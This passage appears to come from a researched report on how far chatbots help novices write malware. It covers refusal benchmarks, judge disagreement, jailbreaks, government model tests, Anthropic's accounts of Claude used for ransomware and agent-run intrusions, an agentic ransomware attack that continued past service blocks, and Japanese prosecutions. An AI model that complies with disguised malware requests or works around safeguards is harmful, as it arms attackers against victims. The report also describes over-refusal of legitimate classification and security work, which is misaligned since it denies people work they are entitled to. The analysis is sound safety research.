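Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen sets comes with a statistic of this kind for its refusal labels. Some teams did compare the judge's labels with human ones on a sample of answers, and others ran the code and recorded what it did. Kappa can also be misleading when a model refuses nearly everything. If two judges each label 95% of the answers as refusals, chance agreement is 90.5%, and judges who agree 90% of the time get a kappa slightly below zero. It therefore makes sense to report the plain rate of agreement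 as well.

### RMCBench and the mix of requests

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models released between 2022 and 2024 with 473 requests. Most were small open-weight models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On average, the models refused 28.71% of the requests. GPT-4 had the sixth-highest refusal rate, at 35.73%, and Llama-2-13B had the highest, at less than half.

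In 282 of the requests, the researchers described a program and asked for the code. In the other 191 they supplied malicious code and asked the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. The models refused 40.36% of the requests that gave a description, but only 11.52% of those that supplied code. The overall rate is a weighted average of these two figures, where *w* is the share of requests that gave a description:

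*overall rate = w × 40.36% + (1 − w) × 11.52%*

In RMCBench, 282 of the 473 requests (about 60%) described the malware in words, and the rest supplied code. The models refused 28.71% of all requests. The same models would have refused 25.9% if the two kinds of request had been evenly mixed, and 37.5% if there had been nine descriptions for every request that supplied code. Models could therefore look much more cautious on one benchmark than on another only because the mix of requests differs.

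The 11.52% is less alarming than it looks because a user who can supply the code already has most of the malware. The part that Chen and colleagues removed for the model to fill in averaged 3.8 lines. They took their samples from public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so a novice could have downloaded the whole program. Translation might help a novice more because it could make leaked malware usable on a system it wasn't written for.

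Refusal rates also depended heavily on wording. The average ranged from 28% to 61% across three groups of differently worded descriptions. In one group, the researchers added jailbreaks from a public website to the kind of request they had also sent without jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 refused 23% of these requests without a jailbreak and 4% with one. But six of the 11 models, including GPT-4, refused more often with a jailbreak. Chen and colleagues point out that most of the jailbreaks were designed for GPT-3.5. Other models may have treated them as signs of a malicious request.

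GPT-4 was also the judge, and labelled all 5,203 answers, including its own. Two of the researchers checked 269 of its labels by hand. It had identified all 60 refusals in that sample but wrongly labelled five other answers as refusals, so the refusal rates are probably about right or slightly too high. It did much worse with meaningless or off-topic answers, labelling 27 of the 38 in the sample as harmful, so an answer that wasn't a refusal was not necessarily malware.

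Few benchmarks also check whether the code works. JAWS-Bench (2025), which does, gave 182 of RMCBench's descriptions to seven models working as coding agents. According to Young and Moody, the agents accepted 61% of the requests on average, but only 27% produced a program that ran from start to finish. The share that did what the user wanted was presumably lower still.

### MalwareBench and the choice of judge

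Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, introduced MalwareBench, which has 320 handwritten requests for malware. They also disguised each request in 11 ways, making 3,520 more versions, and tested 29 models. In their summary, they report that the models refused an average of 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the disguised ones.

The detailed results point to a smaller drop. The results for plain requests list only 12 models, which refused 61.12% on average, while the 49.65% average for disguised requests covers all 29. For those 12 models, the average for disguised requests works out at about 53.5%, so the disguises lowered the refusal rate by roughly 8 percentage points rather than 21. Individual models varied a lot. DeepSeek R1 refused 54% of the plain requests and 34% of the disguised ones, but OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused the disguised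 requests more often than the plain ones.

The average over 11 disguises may also understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one that works. The refusal rate ranged from 32% for the most effective disguise to 73% for the least effective. Attackers can also repeat a request. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice, attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, and the developer may close the account, but a 90% refusal rate still offers less protection than it seems to.

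MalwareBench also shows that the measured refusal rate depends heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues had three models label the same answers, and the average refusal rates were 45%, 63% and 41%. The table below gives the share of disguised requests that each judge labelled as refused.

| Model tested | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 76% | 79% | 77% |
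| DeepSeek R1 | 25% | 50% | 26% |
| WizardCoder (15 billion parameters) | 15% | 38% | 9% |
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 43% | 81% | 40% |
| Average of all 29 models | 45% | 63% | 41% |

The judges' refusal rates for o1-preview are nearly the same, but GPT-4o-mini's rate for R1 is twice that of the other two judges. CodeGen is tiny by current standards and often gave irrelevant answers, many of which GPT-4o-mini probably misclassified as refusals. A model can therefore look safe because it is incompetent, and a more capable successor with the same refusal training would look less safe.

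Li and colleagues also asked three experts to label 300 answers. GPT-4o came closest to the experts, but it matched their labels exactly for only 68% of the answers. That figure slightly understates how well it recognized refusals, because an exact match also required giving the code the same quality score.

Some automatic tests are cruder. AVID (2026), an entry in a public database of AI failures, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2 passed 44 of 56 malware tests. The detector's name, "AnyCode", suggests that it counts any code as a failure, even a harmless program.

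The refusal rate also depends on the kind of malware. In MalwareBench, the models refused 71% of disguised requests for programs that take a website or service offline, but only 38% of those for programs that steal information, a category that presumably includes keyloggers. The difference may exist because legitimate programs are more likely to read files or keyboard input than to disrupt a service.

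### Writing a keylogger and explaining one

A novice attacker who learns how a keylogger works still lacks the skill to write one, but a novice who is given working code doesn't need that skill. For novices, a refusal to write malware therefore matters more than a refusal to explain it. Refusing to explain also does more harm, since students and the people who defend computers need to know how malware works.

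A single refusal rate can hide the difference between refusing to write malware and refusing to explain it. If a test set has equal numbers of both kinds of request, a model that refuses only the requests to write malware and a model that refuses only the requests for explanations would both score 50%.

Real coding models may be closer to the second of these. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished benchmark, in which thirteen models specialised in coding refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer requests for harmful code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The choice of requests may explain this surprising result. The explanation requests in this comparison all come from AdvBench, which covers fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware, so models may have refused because of the subject rather than because they were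 asked for an explanation. AdvBench has also been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train models to refuse its requests.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) sorts 3,133 requests from four existing sets into requests for code and requests for knowledge, using the majority label from five AI models. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes an expanded version with 6,675 requests from eight sets. The models labelled 4,748 of these as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.767, which is conventionally considered substantial.

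The expanded version used a new panel of judges, which gave the same label as the old panel to 94% of the requests that both labeled. Young and Moody take this agreement as evidence that the distinction is real because, they say, the panels had no judge in common, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next sat on both. The other four judges changed, so the agreement is still some evidence, but all the judges were AI models and may share some mistakes.

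One of the new judges ran on a service that blocked 123 of the requests as violations of its content policy, although the judge only had to classify them. This is a small example of over-refusal, and counting such blocks as good behaviour would reward it. Most of the thirteen sets contain only requests that models are supposed to refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Two exceptions are a later version of Meta's CyberSecEval, which measures how often models refuse legitimate security questions, and JailbreakBench, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless one.

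The labelled set lets researchers report separate refusal rates for requests for code and requests for explanations. It doesn't fill the gap that Young and Moody found in their review, because its kappa measures only agreement about what a request asks for. Researchers would still have to check judgements about whether a model's answer is a refusal. More than 99% of the requests that the set takes from each of RMCBench and MalwareBench ask for code, so requests for explanations can't account for the low refusal rates on those benchmarks.

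### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government, found the largest gap between developers. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. R1-0528 is an update of the R1 that Tenable had tested.

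These figures cover more than malware. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* mentions phishing, malware and other forbidden uses. It gives slightly different ranges, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models. Neither account gives a separate figure for malware, so we don't know how often R1-0528 would have complied with a request for a keylogger. In later tests, CAISI scored how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a model can respond to a jailbreak without providing anything useful.

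The comparison warrants some caution, partly because the announcement is openly partisan about American AI and quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran the models itself instead of using the developers' services. This can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so CAISI may have compared DeepSeek's models without extra filters to US models that had them. But gpt-oss is also open-weight, and it apparently did about as well as the other US models. The 86-point gap is also far larger than the 22-point disagreement between MalwareBench's judges. DeepSeek's 2025 models were probably much easier to jailbreak than their American rivals, though the exact gap is uncertain.

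The 94% figure is for a 2025 model. CAISI (2026) evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and reported on its capabilities and cost but not its refusals, which CAISI tested separately.

### Refusals by models released in 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, and of other models, including DeepSeek V4. The tests used 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as developing attack code, carrying out sabotage or evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The testers then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on the model, since a determined attacker would be more likely to do that than to settle for an average one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and when it did answer, the jailbreak tended to make the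 answer less detailed. CAISI judged it potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models tested, including V4. Check Point found that V4 sometimes agreed to write ransomware after its researchers reworded the request.

GLM-5.2's results show that a Chinese open-weight model need not behave as R1-0528 did. But CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which it had to work as an agent and develop an exploit for a known flaw in Chrome. None of the tasks mentioned a malicious purpose, and the model never refused. It would explain both results if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to how a request is framed. In that case, its refusals would stop attackers who are open about their aims, but probably not those who lie.

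The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a more capable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model access to it at the start.

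A published refusal rate for an open-weight model also applies only if nobody has modified the model. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can remove its refusal training, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The published rate is a better guide to what novices encounter when they use an online service.

Other tests of recent models have mostly measured how often they refuse hacking tasks, not how often they refuse to write keyloggers or ransomware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had agents break into computers and copy a model onto them. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) gave eight models from US companies 20 hacking challenges, five times each, to see whether they would notice that the target was a live system and stop. In *MobileCybench* (2026), agents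 looked for security flaws and had to prove each one was real by triggering it. The table shows how often models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused.

| Test | OpenAI models | Anthropic models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | GPT-5: 6%; GPT-5.1: 33%; GPT-5.4: 56% | Opus 4: 0%; Opus 4.5: 14%; Opus 4.6: 10% |
| *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* | GPT-5.2: 62% | Sonnet 4.5: 0%; Opus 4.5: 0% |
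| *MobileCybench* | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% | Opus 4.8: 25%; Opus 5: 42% |

These figures can't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models refuse more often. The first two rows suggest that OpenAI's refuse much more, and the last row suggests the opposite. Most of the models differ from row to row, which may be part of the reason. But Opus 4.5 appears in two rows, and it refused 14% of the time in one test and never in the other. The tasks also differ, and the companies may have given the researchers' accounts different permissions.

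Even a high refusal rate can be misleading. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the challenges in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, but it had first noticed that it was working on a live system in only 13 of those runs. Its other refusals seem to reflect a general wariness of hacking, which would also hinder security professionals. Across all eight models, the model noticed the live system and refused for that reason, as the researchers had hoped, in only 18 of 800 runs.

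Refusal is also harder to define when a model works through many steps. In *MobileCybench*, the refusals by Anthropic's models were blocks imposed by the company's service, and a block didn't always end the run. The service blocked Opus 5 at least once in 42 of its 99 runs, and in seven of those the agent still triggered the flaw.

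## The ransomware seller Anthropic found in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone in the UK had used Claude to make ransomware and was selling it to other criminals. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls this person GTG-5004. Unlike the people who posted ChatGPT's code on forums in 2022 and 2023, who mostly shared scripts, this seller had a price list. Anthropic concluded that the seller depended on AI to make working malware.

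### What the seller offered

The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, and Anthropic reproduces an early advertisement dated 17 January. The ransomware cost $400 alone or $800 as part of a kit for running an extortion business, and a separate tool cost $1,200. Anthropic says the ransomware had features to resist analysis and stop victims from recovering their files, and that it became more sophisticated as the seller kept prompting Claude. The seller claimed that the products were "for educational and research use only", which is hard to believe because the seller advertised them on criminal forums.

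Anthropic calls the business ransomware-as-a-service but lists only fixed prices. The large rental operations take a share of each ransom, so they lose money when their software fails. A seller who charges a fixed price in advance earns the same whether or not the customer extorts anyone, so has less reason to care whether the ransomware works. WormGPT's sellers also took money from customers who got nothing for it.

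Claude must have complied with many of the seller's requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many Claude refused, which model the seller used, or what the seller said the code was for. So we can't tell how malicious the requests looked or whether the seller needed a jailbreak.

The evidence that the ransomware worked is reasonable but incomplete. Anthropic analysed it, called it capable, and wrote that people like this seller are distributing tools that can get past security software. But Anthropic doesn't report running the program on a protected computer, and the video demonstrations in some of the advertisements came from the seller. Anthropic's opinion is stronger evidence than a forum member's boast, but weaker than a test like Tenable's.

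### Whether the seller needed Claude

Anthropic based its judgement on what the seller apparently couldn't do without help. The seller did not seem able to write the encryption, the features that resist analysis, or the parts that deal with the inner workings of Windows, or to fix problems in the more complex components. A chatbot's developer is well placed to notice this, because it can learn a lot from people's questions about what they don't know.

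Anthropic doesn't publish any of the questions the seller asked Claude. The same report gives more detail about another case, in which North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at American companies. It breaks down what they used Claude for and includes simulated examples of their messages, one of which asks how to use Outlook. For the ransomware seller, it reproduces forum advertisements, which show what the seller was offering but not how little they knew.

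An outsider can't easily rule out that the seller could have written the ransomware but was too lazy to. Many competent programmers now hand whole tasks to AI, and a request to Claude for encryption code looks much the same whether or not the person could have written it themselves. Repeated failed attempts to fix the code would be better evidence that the seller depended on Claude, and Anthropic may well have seen some.

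Anthropic's wording also becomes more confident. The report first says that the seller "appears" dependent on AI, but its later discussion of the implications refers simply to people who cannot implement basic encryption. Anthropic's shorter announcement says that without Claude the seller "could not" write or repair the core of the malware. Both documents classify the case as "no-code malware", but the announcement also says that the seller had "only basic coding skills". Someone with those skills may know just enough to benefit from AI coding tools, unlike the novices in Hughes and colleagues' study.

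The date of the advertisement is another reason for doubt. If GTG-5004 depended on AI as heavily as Anthropic thinks, Claude was already writing and repairing ransomware two months before Tenable found that R1 couldn't repair a simple keylogger. This is possible, since Claude may have been a better programmer than R1, and Anthropic says the early versions had only basic features. But the seller may have done more of the repairs than Anthropic realised.

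The "no-code" label fits the report's second case even less well, because the Russian-speaking developer who used Claude to write malware had a strong knowledge of Windows and low-level programming. Within two hours of Claude generating the code, samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. They were submitted from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the developer may already have been using the malware against people, though the developer or a security researcher could have submitted some of the files. Even so, Anthropic has better evidence of real use for this expert's malware than for the ransomware seller's.

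### Buyers who never use a chatbot

Many novices who ask a chatbot for malware would give up when the model refused or the code failed to run. Someone who buys finished ransomware avoids both problems. If one persistent person with basic skills can get a program working, anyone with $400 can buy a copy, and the chatbot's developer will never see the buyers.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when the novices who succeed can sell their ransomware. Suppose 1,000 novices try to make ransomware with a chatbot and only one succeeds, a success rate of 0.1%. If that novice sells copies to 50 people, 51 people have ransomware, and 50 of them may never have used a chatbot. A trial that compared novices with and without AI would miss this effect, because it would measure only what the participants could do themselves.

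Malware spread in the same way before chatbots could write it, which weakens this argument. A new seller adds to the danger only if the product is cheaper, better or easier to get than those already on the market. GTG-5004's $400 price is well below the $2,000 that the NCSC reported for one family's source code. But source code is worth more because the buyer can alter and resell it, and the rental schemes charge nothing upfront.

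Many small sellers could still cause trouble, even if none offered anything remarkable, because antivirus companies would have more unfamiliar programs to deal with and the police would have more people to find. Anthropic expects AI to speed up the development of new variants, but one seller is little evidence that this is happening.

A seller who depends on AI is also easier to disrupt than one who doesn't. Hughes and colleagues describe how customers of criminal tools often need help, and a seller who can't troubleshoot without Claude can offer little once Anthropic closes the account. The seller would also struggle to update the ransomware after antivirus companies had learned to recognise it. They could switch to another model, and Anthropic wouldn't see this because it can monitor only its own service.

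Anthropic banned the account, alerted its partners, and introduced new methods for detecting malware that people upload to Claude or write with it. The ban could not stop anyone from using copies the seller had already sold, and nobody outside the seller's business knows whether there were any. Anthropic's report doesn't identify any buyers or victims, give a figure for the seller's income, or mention an arrest. It says that the seller was "successfully marketing" the packages, but this may mean only that the seller posted advertisements.

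The report's best evidence of harm comes from its main case, in which someone used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a data theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. The attacker threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000, but didn't encrypt the victims' files, so the case didn't involve ransomware. The attacker wasn't an obvious novice either. Anthropic calls this person sophisticated, and they had given Claude instructions about their preferred methods.

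### Evidence that only Anthropic can see

Nobody outside Anthropic can read the seller's conversations with Claude to check whether the seller was as helpless as the company says. Admitting that Claude helped write ransomware is embarrassing for Anthropic, so that part is probably true. But the story also makes Claude look powerful and Anthropic's investigators look vigilant, and both impressions are stronger if the seller knew very little. Anthropic adds that its cases probably reflect how criminals use all the leading models, but it offers no data from other companies.

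Outsiders can at least look for the advertisements, but Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware for sale that made real use of AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, because the Cambridge archive may not cover the forums that GTG-5004 used, and sellers have little reason to tell customers that a chatbot wrote the product. If they don't mention it, researchers who study forums will tend to miss them, and each AI company will know only about the sellers who use its own models.

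Anthropic could settle some of these questions by letting independent specialists read the conversations and test the ransomware. Without that, it is fairly certain that Claude helped make the ransomware and plausible that the seller couldn't have made it alone, but the harm is unknown.

### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" makes a much broader claim than the earlier report. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI ran commands on victims' systems or coordinated teams of agents that did. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

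The cases are better evidence that attackers need fewer people than that they need less skill. A French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 organisations. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50. Anthropic says campaigns like these would previously have required teams of skilled operators. But two members of the Chinese-speaking group were studying computing at university, and one of them had interned at a security company. Another attacker's methods matched those of Russian state espionage. Neither that attacker nor the Chinese-speaking group sounds like a novice. The activist might have been one, but a good programmer working much faster than before could have left a very similar record.

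Anthropic's heading comes closer to fitting some criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. They gave their AI agents general goals, such as finding valuable data, and left the agents to work out the details. Anthropic thinks the criminals often may not have understood the systems they had broken into. If so, AI was replacing knowledge as well as labour. Most of these intrusions began with stolen passwords or other credentials, which criminals have long been able to buy.

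Anthropic qualifies its claim by noting that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. It also notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious ones, so an attack that runs by itself is not necessarily more harmful. The report describes its cases as the most notable rather than typical misuse, so they can't show how often people with little skill succeed.

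The extortionists in these cases typically stole data and threatened to leak or sell it. This kind of extortion doesn't require a program that encrypts files, so a chatbot's refusal to write ransomware wouldn't prevent it. The extortionists still had to break in and find something worth stealing, and they were handing that work to agents.

All the hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the attackers did considerable damage with them. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models. The only misuse of those models in the report was a case of distillation, which means training another model on their answers. Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. The safeguards may explain why Anthropic found no hacking, but fewer criminals may have had access to the models, or Anthropic may have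 missed some misuse.

### Attacks that an agent carries out

The security company Sysdig reported JADEPUFFER, the agent-run attack of July 2026, as the first documented case of its kind. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into a server, moved on to a database, encrypted 1,342 records and left a ransom note. It got past one failed login in 31 seconds, but it reportedly never saved the encryption key, so paying wouldn't have recovered the data. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) said there was "no human at the keyboard". Clark later explained that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and supplied the database password, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. Sysdig hasn't named the victim, and it couldn't see how the attacker had set up the agent. It also couldn't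 confirm that the agent had copied any data, or tell whether the payment address was the attacker's or an example the model had reproduced from its training data. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought the attacker seemed like an unskilled amateur, according to Scholes (2026) in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. If Walton is right, an agent took a novice through almost the whole attack but left them without a key to sell to the victim. Sysdig said on 20 July that the same attacker had returned with purpose-built ransomware, but it based this on a shared contact address, according to Mascellino (2026) in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. In October, Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) still described a single vendor's report as the basis for the account of the original attack.

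In November 2026 the security company Bitdefender described a ransomware attack on schools in the UK that seemed to have been carried out partly by a person and partly by an agent. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, bases this largely on timing. After a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, however much of the command had changed, whereas moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu thinks a person was choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries. But Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it doesn't know which model was involved or whether the attacker was copying text to and from a chatbot.

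Baciu distinguishes between AI that writes malware, as Claude did for GTG-5004, and AI that operates an attack. The attacker in the schools case was an affiliate of an established ransomware operation called 3AM and didn't need a chatbot to write the ransomware. The AI seems to have helped the attacker spread from one school's network to others. Customers who bought a $400 program from GTG-5004 would still have needed the skill to do that themselves.

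## Prosecutions in Japan, 2024 to 2026

Criminal cases can offer better evidence about novices than Anthropic's account of the ransomware seller, because police can search a suspect's devices and investigate their background, and a court may examine what they find. Japan has had several cases involving chatbots since 2024, and in one, a court convicted a man who seems to have been a novice.

### The man from Kawasaki

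In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man from Kawasaki, a city near Tokyo, on suspicion of using generative AI to make a program similar to ransomware. He was a former factory worker and not an expert on malware, according to The Japan Times (2024). He told police he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he could do anything if he used AI.

The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) describes how the man used his home computer and smartphone to combine information from AI systems available online. He reportedly asked about encrypting files and demanding a ransom but hid his purpose. At least some of the systems complied, though it isn't clear which. Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), which summarises Japanese press reports, says that prosecutors described one of the systems as an "unofficial version" of ChatGPT.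 The man apparently knew about the safeguards on mainstream chatbots and chose services with weaker ones. If so, the safeguards deterred him from using mainstream chatbots but did not stop him from getting help from other services.

It is less clear whether the program worked. Japan's National Police Agency (警察庁) says in *令和６年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2025) that the program could overwrite and destroy the data in files. This may just be a formal description of encryption, because the man would have had nothing to sell back to his victims if the program had really destroyed their files. According to The Japan Times, police believed that the malware had done no damage and that he had failed to obtain another program he needed to use it in practice.

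The man told Kyodo News that he had created the code in under six hours, according to the cryptocurrency news site Protos. That is surprisingly fast for a beginner using the chatbots of March 2023. Even two years later, Tenable's researchers had to repair all the ransomware they got from DeepSeek R1. His program may have been very simple, or he may have counted only the time it took to get code that looked complete.

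On 25 October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years, so he would normally go to prison only if he reoffended in that time. He was reportedly the first person in Japan convicted of a crime involving generative AI (Dissent, 2024, *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*). The judge called his motives "selfish", but the court suspended the sentence because he had admitted the charges and shown remorse.

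The man also said that he lacked IT skills and could not have made the program without AI, according to *日本首例!日媒:25岁男子利用AI制造计算机病毒,被判刑* (潘, 2024), a Chinese summary of Yomiuri Shimbun reporting. This is some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot enabled a novice to write malware. Unlike the people who posted on criminal forums, he had no customers or rivals to impress. But he had a reason to seem harmless, since a defendant who blames the AI may look less dangerous than one who knows how to program.

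Even if he was right, he meant only that he couldn't have written the program himself. He had learned online how to question AI systems, so he could probably also have found leaked ransomware or a rental scheme there. He already had some criminal experience from obtaining SIM cards fraudulently. The same article says he would probably have used the malware if police hadn't arrested him over the SIM cards. But that arrest came in March 2024, about a year after he made the program, so he had plenty of time to attack someone. He apparently didn't, perhaps because he never got the missing part.

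### When writing malware is a crime

Article 168-2 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to create a malicious program, so prosecutors didn't need to show that the man had attacked anyone. The offence covers anyone who, without a legitimate reason, makes a program to run on other people's computers and give them improper commands against the user's intentions. Security researchers who make ransomware to study it, as Tenable's did, would normally fall outside the offence because they don't intend to run it on other people's computers in this way.

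The article also covers source code that contains the improper commands but can't yet run on a computer. Trend Micro says that the indictment in the Kawasaki case concerned source code. The conviction is therefore good evidence that the man set out to make ransomware and produced code for it, but not proof that the ransomware would have worked against a victim.

The maximum penalty for the offence is three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. Prosecutors asked for four years in the Kawasaki case, so the sentence presumably covered other crimes too, such as the SIM card fraud. The sentence is therefore a poor guide to how severely Japanese courts would punish someone only for writing malware with a chatbot.

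British law is similar. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a program intending that someone will use it to commit a computer misuse offence. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Supplying a program is also a crime if the supplier believes that someone is likely to use it in that way. A person who advertised ransomware on criminal forums from the UK, as Anthropic's seller apparently did, could be guilty even if nobody bought it.

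The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no general offence of writing malware. It punishes people who break into computers or intentionally cause damage by knowingly sending code, or who attempt or conspire to do either. Prosecutors would therefore probably need evidence that someone like the Kawasaki man had started an attack or agreed with others to carry one out. A separate US law bans making or selling devices designed mainly to intercept communications secretly, and it may cover some keyloggers.

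Differences in national law affect which novices appear in court records. In Japan, police who search a suspect's computer for another reason can bring a case over malware that nobody has used. A similar discovery in the US might lead to no charge. So the Japanese cases don't show that novices in Japan are more likely than those elsewhere to make malware with chatbots.

### Teenagers who could already program

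In July 2026 Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old boy on suspicion of cancelling 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service run by Bandai Namco Filmworks. Police say he used ChatGPT to create the program that cancelled the accounts. The cancellations took less than four hours on 4 November 2025, and the company suspended the service. The boy has admitted the allegation, according to *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press carried by Tuoi Tre News.

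He had started learning to program in about the fourth year of elementary school. Police say he found the weakness in Bandai Channel's system himself, by analysing its data traffic. Once he knew about it, writing a program to exploit it repeatedly was probably one of the easier parts of the attack. When the company blocked his access, he got round the blocks about 30 times. A novice with the same chatbot might not have found the weakness or known how to get round the blocks.

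Bandai Namco Filmworks said the attack might also have exposed up to 1,366,000 items of personal information. Police had found no misuse of members' information by July, according to the Taiwanese report *15歲少年駭入萬代頻道！用ChatGPT攻擊...4.6萬會員遭強制退會* (楊, 2026).

The Bandai program was an attack tool, but not malware in the sense that a keylogger or ransomware is. It ran on the boy's own computer, did what he wanted, and sent false information to a company's server. Police arrested him for alleged obstruction of business, not for creating a malicious program. A chatbot may also have little reason to refuse to write such a program if it doesn't know about the weakness, because software that sends many requests to a website has many legitimate uses.

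A 17-year-old from Osaka had even clearer technical skills. Tokyo police arrested him in December 2025 over a cyberattack that January on the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he had programmed since elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. He allegedly used a program made with ChatGPT to obtain about 7.25 million sets of membership information, with help from an unidentified accomplice. Police think ChatGPT helped him create and modify the program because he didn't openly tell it he was planning an attack. He admitted the charges and said it was fun to find weaknesses in systems. Police had not confirmed any misuse of the information.

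The National Police Agency (警察庁) report *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026) lists this case under a heading about using AI to create a malicious program, but police arrested him for unauthorised access and obstruction of business. Like the Bandai program, the program attacked a service from outside, sending about 7.24 million improper commands to the cafe company's server. A count of AI-written malware cases based on the agency's headings would wrongly include this one.

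According to the same part of the review, AI is thought to make it easier for people without expertise to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. A prize-winning programmer is a poor example of this, though the claim may be true. In another case in the review, Osaka police arrested an unemployed 36-year-old man and others in June 2025 for allegedly using AI to modify a fake shopping site that collected people's login details. The review doesn't describe the man's technical skills, and a fake website isn't malware.

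### How much credit ChatGPT deserves

Accounts of a third case involving teenagers differ on what the chatbot did. In early 2025 Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16. The boys had allegedly broken into customers' accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile, taken out new phone contracts and sold at least 2,500 of them for about 7.5 million yen (roughly $50,000) in cryptocurrency. AFP, in a report carried by The Jordan Times, says that the boys developed their program using ChatGPT. Automaton, a site that mainly covers video games, says that they used ChatGPT to make the scheme faster and more efficient, and Trend Micro gives a similar account. The chatbot might have been essential to the crime if AFP is right, but going by the other two accounts, it may only have improved an existing program.

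The National Police Agency puts even less emphasis on AI. Its 2026 review describes how the boys used other people's IDs and passwords and exploited the company's weak identity checks for additional phone lines. Only one sentence mentions that they also misused generative AI. The boys had bought the login details online, and no chatbot could have supplied them. The agency says two other 16-year-olds later copied the method, and it doesn't mention AI in their case. They seem to have needed only the idea and some stolen passwords.

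Police can be better placed than forum researchers to establish that someone used a chatbot, because they can seize devices and question suspects. Whether the person needed it is much harder for them to establish. They have no reason to find out how long a 15-year-old programmer would have taken to write the same code alone, since the answer doesn't affect whether he committed the crime. Reporters also have good reason to put ChatGPT in the headline. For experienced programmers like the Bandai and Kaikatsu suspects, the most likely benefit was saved time, which fits what Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums.

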